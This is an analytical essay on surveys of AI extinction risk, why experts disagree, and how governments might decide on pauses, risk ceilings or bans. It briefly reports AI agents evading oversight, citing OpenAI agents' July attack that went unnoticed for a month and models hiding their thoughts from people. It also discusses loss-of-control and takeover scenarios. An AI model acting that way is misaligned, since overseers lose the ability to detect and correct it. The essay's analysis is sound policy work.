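The 2023 survey gives direct evidence that a question's wording affects the answers. AI Impacts asked some randomly chosen respondents a narrower question about the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, twice the figure for AI causing the same outcome in any way. An event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it, so mentioning loss of control probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

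Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer". Some required respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully.

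Dietterich's first objection is right about some of the questions, but the question that produced the 5% did not include that assumption. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, made a complaint that applies better to this question, which did not specify how AI would cause the catastrophe, what it would be able to do or when. Two respondents who answered 5% may therefore have been thinking of quite different events.

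Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That justifies asking the question, but not treating the median answer as a measurement of the risk. Open questions, in turn, can miss concerns that respondents hold but don't name. Only 3% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents named existential risk without prompting, but 77% of Field's agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Much of that difference arises because O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to choose one worry, while Field asked them to accept or reject a statement.

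### Who chooses to answer

Most people invited to take such surveys do not complete them. About 14% of those invited answered the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in their analysis are about 4% of those invited.

Low response rates matter only if the people who answered hold different views from those who did not. In 2023, half of those who answered the extinction question gave 5% or more. The share among everyone invited would be 7% if all those who ignored the invitation would have given less than 5%, and 93% if they would all have given 5% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey itself doesn't show where the true share lies between them.

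Dietterich's refusal suggests that some sceptics don't respond because they dislike the questions, which would raise the survey's risk estimates. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who also did not respond, thinks busy senior people are more likely to ignore such requests, but it is unclear whether that would raise or lower the estimates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust the survey's methods are.

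Surveying a different profession can change the answer even more. Attendees at a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25%, as one would expect from people who mostly chose this career because they think the risk is high. But most of the American security practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed put the probability of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%.

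In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the main question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among researchers. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models' agreement is therefore not independent evidence about the risk, and people who ask a chatbot may wrongly conclude that experts agree.

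### Whether unfamiliarity explains the sceptics

Field's survey supports the simple explanation that sceptics have not studied the arguments. Of the 111 respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although the argument that AI could take over depends on it. Only 21% knew it fairly well or better. The respondents least concerned about AI were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better.

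Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single AI safety fellowship. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so either group could argue that the other was less informed.

Rosenberg and colleagues' project is a better test because the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments. They still changed their estimates by only 0.02 percentage points. The sceptics were a small group, chosen because they disagreed strongly with the other side, so typical researchers might be easier to persuade. Unfamiliarity may explain why many researchers have no firm opinion on takeover, but it does not explain why well-informed people disagree by a factor of more than 100.

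### Speed and general outlook

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain part of the remaining disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and superforecaster expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same through 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by then. The experts also predicted that losses from cybercrime in 2031 would be about 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Two people who agree on the dangers at each speed could therefore give very different estimates if only one expects rapid progress.

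O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Among Field's respondents, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Both surveys predate the results of 2026, and researchers' views may have changed a great deal since.

Experts' views of the risk also vary with what they believe AI is. Field found that opinions fall into two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, people can always turn it off, and others overstate the risks. They also want AGI sooner. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and compare it to a new species. Academics' agreement that people can always turn off misbehaving AI averaged 2.9 on a scale from 1 (strongly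 disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while safety researchers' agreement averaged 1.3.

Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar division in how people think about the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within decades seem very unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much with forecasting.

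Both starting points have weaknesses. Superforecasters, who tended to expect slow change, were among those who most underestimated recent progress in AI. The comparison with extinct mammals is imperfect because people build AI, test it and decide what to let it do, while those mammals had no such control over humans. Arguments about AI alone are unlikely to move someone whose estimate rests mainly on one of these general views, which may be why estimates changed so little in eight weeks.

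For both groups, one of the most informative signs was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among trusted peers suggests that they have learned something new, though it could also reflect pressure to conform.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil locate their disagreement

In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed their differences on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they agreed on much more than he had expected.

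Kokotajlo thinks that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control and misaligned AI will be in charge. He said this to correct Patel, who had begun by saying that Kokotajlo believes AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Patel's version replaced loss of control with death and left out the condition about slowing down. Without the correction, their disagreement would have looked larger than it was.

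Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. Erdil put the chance of a very large one within about three years at 10 to 20%, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher figure. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and he expects AI's current weaknesses, such as how much data it needs to learn, to disappear fairly quickly after that. Both agreed that the difference is not enormous, and that even Erdil's figure is high enough for the world to need a serious plan.

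The second crux was how AI systems that greatly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. An invented example shows how the two cruxes combine. Suppose Kokotajlo gives an explosion 50% and loss of control after it 70%, while Erdil gives 15% and 20%. Their estimates of losing control in this way are then

0.50 × 0.70 = 35% and 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%.

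The two men differ by a factor of about 3.3 on the first crux and 3.5 on the second. Neither difference is extreme, but multiplied together they make one man's risk estimate almost 12 times the other's. If they agreed about speed, their estimates would still differ by a factor of 3.5.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, whereas Kokotajlo wants a substantial slowdown. But both said that if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China.

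Their first crux should be resolved much sooner than the dispute between the 2023 groups could have been, because those groups' median dates for AI displacing humans were four centuries apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and for 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any game sold on Steam, a large online store, and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed. Even if Erdil's predictions for 2027 come true and Kokotajlo's doesn't, superintelligence could still arrive in 2028 or 2029. The second crux is harder to test in advance, because how kindly AI systems behave while people can switch them off is limited evidence of how they would behave once people couldn't.

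## How to decide when neither the date nor the odds are known

Governments and companies have to choose a policy on superintelligence before experts agree about it, because carrying on as before is itself a policy. The usual way to compare risky options is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. That requires a probability of catastrophe, and published estimates range from effectively zero to 99%.

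### Whether p(doom) can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on any of these probabilities. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for existential risk from AI.

One way to estimate the odds is to count similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's crash risk from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Forecasters have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused are no better a guide. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points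 out that a trend in such deaths would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe today's technology rather than the kind people fear.

A forecaster could also rely on a tested theory. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Forecasters have no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments respond to it.

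The remaining way to check a forecast is to look at the forecaster's track record. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A good record on elections is therefore almost no evidence of whether a forecaster's 1% for extinction should have been one in a million.

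This is a strong objection to precise figures, but it does not show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, since they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. If they had to trust anyone's estimates, they would trust superforecasters over AI experts. Since then, superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than the experts have.

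The usual reply to people who refuse to estimate the risk is that their decisions still imply an estimate. A government that lets companies build superintelligence is acting as if the risk were too small to justify stopping them. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They also argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the belief that superintelligence is safe enough to build is just as controversial, and acting on it exposes everyone to the danger.

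In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that probabilities are useful in policy because they make forecasters accountable, and that they can be used alongside scenarios. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that policymakers can ask experts for things other than a probability. For example, an expert who answers "between 1% and 30%" is more open about their ignorance than one who answers "10%". The usefulness of such a wide range depends on the decision.

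### The argument from high stakes

Some arguments for caution need only a minimum probability. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives one in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*:

1. It is only a matter of time before humanity develops superintelligence, and there is at least a 1% chance that this will happen within five years.
2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, gradual disempowerment is a credible danger.
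3. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, and a 1% chance of building something that humanity might not survive is such a risk.
4. AI risk therefore warrants urgent research and precautions.

The conclusion leaves open which precautions to take and how much to spend on them. A critic commenting on the essay put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade far below 1%, which is very hard to defend after the progress of 2026. The critic's better objection was that many companies, universities and governments already work on AI safety, and that research on a technology that does not exist may achieve little. Incidents such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents have since given researchers real failures to study, but Chappell's argument does not show how much more research would help.

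Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. By the same logic, if extinction is bad enough, almost any probability of it outweighs everything else. If the future could contain 10^16 people, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving it would be worth 10,000 lives on average. Anyone with a far-fetched story about the end of the world could then demand a fortune to prevent it.

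The argument from high stakes does not need tiny probabilities or enormous numbers of future people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people alive today. A median estimate of 5% among AI researchers is also far higher than one in a trillion. The comparison with Pascal is a stronger objection to particular projects. A project that lowered the risk by one in a billion would save eight of today's people on average, so calling it the world's top priority would require counting enormous numbers of future people. If a policy could easily raise the risk instead of lowering it, high stakes are also a reason to be careful with the policy.

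Thorstad, who thinks the evidence for an intelligence explosion is too weak to support large estimates of the risk, also doubts that reducing existential risk is worth as much as its advocates claim. His argument in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) is mathematical. Suppose that the risk of extinction is r in every century, and that each century humanity survives has a value of v. Surviving this century is then worth v/r on average, counting all the centuries that might follow. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, they raise the chance of survival by f × r, so they gain

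f × r × v/r = f × v.

If the risk is the same every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 1% or 50%, because a high risk also means that humanity will probably not last long afterwards. Someone who thinks the risk is high and will stay high therefore cannot also claim that reducing it now has astronomical value.

The result changes if the risk is high now but falls later. If it is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century gives an expected 1,000 more centuries, and cutting the 20% by a tenth, to 18%, adds an expected 20. The creation of superintelligence might be a temporary danger of this kind, especially if safe superintelligence would protect people from other threats. But that claim needs its own evidence, and gradual disempowerment or misuse could remain dangerous for centuries. Thorstad's argument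 is therefore a good reason to distrust astronomical figures, but it does not affect the figure of 80 million lives, which doesn't depend on any assumption about later centuries.

### Acting now or waiting for evidence

Waiting makes sense if clearer evidence will arrive while people can still act on it. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), an essay in TIME, argues that it won't. Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of superintelligence at about 50%, expects the outcome to be decided in the next two to ten years, and wants to pause AI development now. He says the figure is imprecise and reflects how many basic questions about AI remain unresolved. Unresolved questions alone don't support 50% over 5%, but his case for a pause depends less on that number than on his claim that the answers will come too late.

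An invented example shows how much this claim matters. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 and a precaution costs c and removes the danger completely. The danger is real with probability p. If it is real and people wait, there is a probability q that clear evidence arrives in time for them to take the precaution after all. Acting now costs c, while waiting costs, on average,

p × [q × c + (1 − q) × 100].

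Acting now is better if p is above these values:

| Cost of the precaution | Evidence has a 90% chance of arriving in time | Evidence has a 50% chance of arriving in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 17% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 71% | 33% |

If the precaution only halved the danger, these thresholds would be up to twice as high. An expert who puts the risk between 1% and 30% can therefore recommend the precaution with the lowest threshold with confidence, but not the one with the highest. This makes the two sides closer than they sound, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

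The evidence about q is mixed. AI companies slowed some of their training after the incidents of 2026, but OpenAI had overlooked its agents' behaviour for more than a month. Newer models may also give less warning. According to a summary of Irving's essay in *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks an AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, coordination with other agents, and hiding its thoughts from people, which the most capable models increasingly do.

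Warnings also achieve little if no one has the power to act on them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed American framework under which a government body would test AI models before release but could not block them. If the tests were not finished by a deadline, the company could release the model. The institute adds that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the incidents it covers still have no settled definition. Better monitoring and clearer powers would raise q, so they are worth pursuing even for those who want to wait.

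Acting too early can also do harm. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes before it is useful, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Badly designed rules could replace real safety work with paperwork. If a pause exempted national security, research could move to the armed forces, which face less outside scrutiny and have more interest in destructive uses.

### Limiting both danger and delay

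A government that slows AI down has to worry about rivals as well as safety. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* asks whether it could promise to keep the danger below a fixed ceiling and also keep development from falling more than a year behind. The model covers the 18 months, at full speed, between AI that automates coding and AI that dominates top human experts. At each moment,

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S).

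S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard, and the central unknown is how quickly research adds to it. Gan derives the minimum in four steps:

1. The ceiling is a hazard of about 0.05 a month for the whole industry. Without any safety knowledge, simply running the final model would have a hazard of 2.8 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger 5.8 times.
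3. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months if developers spend all their computing power on safety. The whole task takes about 17 months.
4. The government can allow 30 months: 18 at full speed plus a year's delay. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

In practice, developers also need some computing power to build the models. In Gan's solution, they spend a year on safety alone, then follow their original path a year late and put all their spare computing power into safety. This works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value; between 57% and 69%, the answer is unknown. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. But customers would get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the services' value over five years. If the government could be sure that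 productivity was at least the assumed value, a shorter learning period of 7.5 months would be enough, and the five-year loss would fall to 4%.

These percentages follow from the AI Futures Project's guesses, so they are not forecasts. The more useful result is general: nobody can honestly promise to limit both danger and delay without a lower bound on how well safety research works, and no one has measured that. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that reserved most computing power for customers and safety would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because developers would spend longer running each dangerous model. Under the same assumption, making developers do research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

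A ceiling on danger also requires someone to measure the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can. Assessors may find it easier to judge one company's systems and safeguards than the fate of humanity, but METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate even for the models of July 2026. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but they set only the pace of development. The risk would still depend on how productive safety research turns out to be.

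### The best time to launch

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* favors moving sooner, because he counts the people who would die during a delay. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

His analysis considers only the interests of people alive today. In the simplest version, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it succeeds and ends ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once gives them a longer life on average when

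(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can still be better if safety work is lowering x. To match an average of 40 remaining years, the model gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying in every year of delay, about three times today's actual death rate. Delay therefore pays only while the risk is falling fast enough to make up for those deaths. Bostrom calculates these waiting times:

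| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety work makes little progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast, so the longest delays come when progress is moderate. Some of these delays still leave a very high risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people would launch after eight months, when the chance of killing everyone was still about 19%.

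Counting future generations can justify a much longer delay, because ordinary deaths then matter much less than the chance that something other than AI ends humanity during the delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that background risk against the risk from superintelligence. In a model of this kind, waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk has fallen to roughly the yearly background risk divided by the yearly rate of safety progress. With Carlsmith's background risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, that threshold is about 1%. An AI risk that starts at 20% takes 29 years to fall that far, whereas Bostrom's calculation gave a delay of eight months.

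Steady progress for 29 years is a generous assumption, and stopping everyone from building superintelligence for that long would be very hard. Even so, the gap shows how much the best date depends on whose interests count. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he does not endorse its viewpoint all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more complex view. Binder warns that people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be good for humanity. A company's leaders could therefore launch too soon even if they fully understood the danger.

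Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after AGI exists, so in his more detailed models it is usually best to pause then. For initial risks of 20% to 50%, the best pause mostly lasts between four and 16 months. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds that deciding in response to safety tests works better than fixing a date in advance, provided the people in charge are willing to stop when the results are bad.

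Bostrom and Gan both favour a fairly short pause close to the dangerous period, but they disagree about when it should start. In Gan's main scenario, Bostrom's pause would come too late. Pausing stops reducing the risk about 16 months into the 18-month period, and by the end, just running the latest model carries about a 45% chance of catastrophe each month. Which of them is right depends mainly on whether developers can safely keep a finished AGI in the laboratory while they study it.

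Gan also tested assumptions closer to Bostrom's, in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and early knowledge loses half its value. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves from the beginning to month nine, but this leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for starting at the beginning. If Bostrom is right about research, pausing early would therefore add little risk, whereas pausing late could be disastrous if Gan is right about the danger.

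### Policies under early and late arrival

A good policy has to work reasonably well whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2045.

| Policy | If superintelligence could arrive before 2030 | If it could not arrive until after 2040 | Cost if the danger is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | The world relies on today's safeguards | Safety depends on companies and governments preparing anyway | None |
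| Build safeguards | They may not be ready | There is time to test and improve them | Low |
| Slow down when a set condition is met | Helps if the condition is met in time and developers comply | Costs little until then | Moderate |
| International ban | Protects most, if states agree in time and comply | Has to last for decades while computing gets cheaper | High |

Continuing on the current course has the clearest weakness, because it is the best option only if the danger is small or somebody solves the problem without being prompted. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restrictions on AI development, want governments to take some action.

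Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid overregulating AI now and build up their ability to regulate it later. They argue that stricter precautions could push development to countries with less oversight and delay AI's benefits. By the thresholds in the invented example, building this ability is worthwhile even for someone who thinks the risk is about 1%. The proposal is weakest if superintelligence arrives early, because a government that had only begun hiring experts by the time AI research was fully automated would have little ability to regulate it.

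Several proposals would prepare for a slowdown without starting one. The July letter from AI company employees, which the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence also signed, says society may need "the option to buy time" (as reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark). IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States and China use their talks on AI to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI, and calls for institutions that can evaluate the most advanced models.

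For an actual slowdown in the United States, the AI Futures Project suggests four options:

- a temporary pause in improving the most advanced AI, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research;
- a rule that companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old;
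- a cap on the existential risk each company may run.

Amodei argues that slowing down could allow a year or two for safety work. The main objection is that rivals would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan's results suggest that a year could be enough, but only if safety research is productive. Companies could also pass off capability research as safety research, which is hard for a regulator to detect.

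In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, Irving expects superintelligence in two to three years and thinks a slowdown should already have begun. He says that agreement among fewer than ten people, including the heads of the leading companies and of a few countries, could be enough to slow AI down, but that none of the company heads wants to slow down alone. An agreement is easier to negotiate among so few people, but they can keep it only if other companies do not overtake them.

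In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban that also covers the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms. Their position is consistent with their estimates, because if disaster is almost certain and the evidence will come too late, even a precaution that requires great sacrifice is worthwhile. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, the same ban would be justified only if it required far less sacrifice than they expect or could be short.

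Bostrom objects that a temporary ban could become permanent if it were tightly enforced worldwide, because no country could continue the research. Humanity would then never get the benefits. Enforcement might also require a powerful surveillance system, which could itself lead to tyranny. If enforcement were loose, research would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. He would prefer that a leading company use its lead to work on safety, because that pause would end when a competitor caught up. If American and Chinese projects were level, he suggests that both could stop large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

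A slowdown agreed between countries and a lasting ban both need such inspections, so governments can prepare them before choosing between the two. Preparing early matters most if superintelligence is close. If both sides decided to pause in 2028 but needed two years to set up inspections, neither could check before 2030 that the other had stopped.
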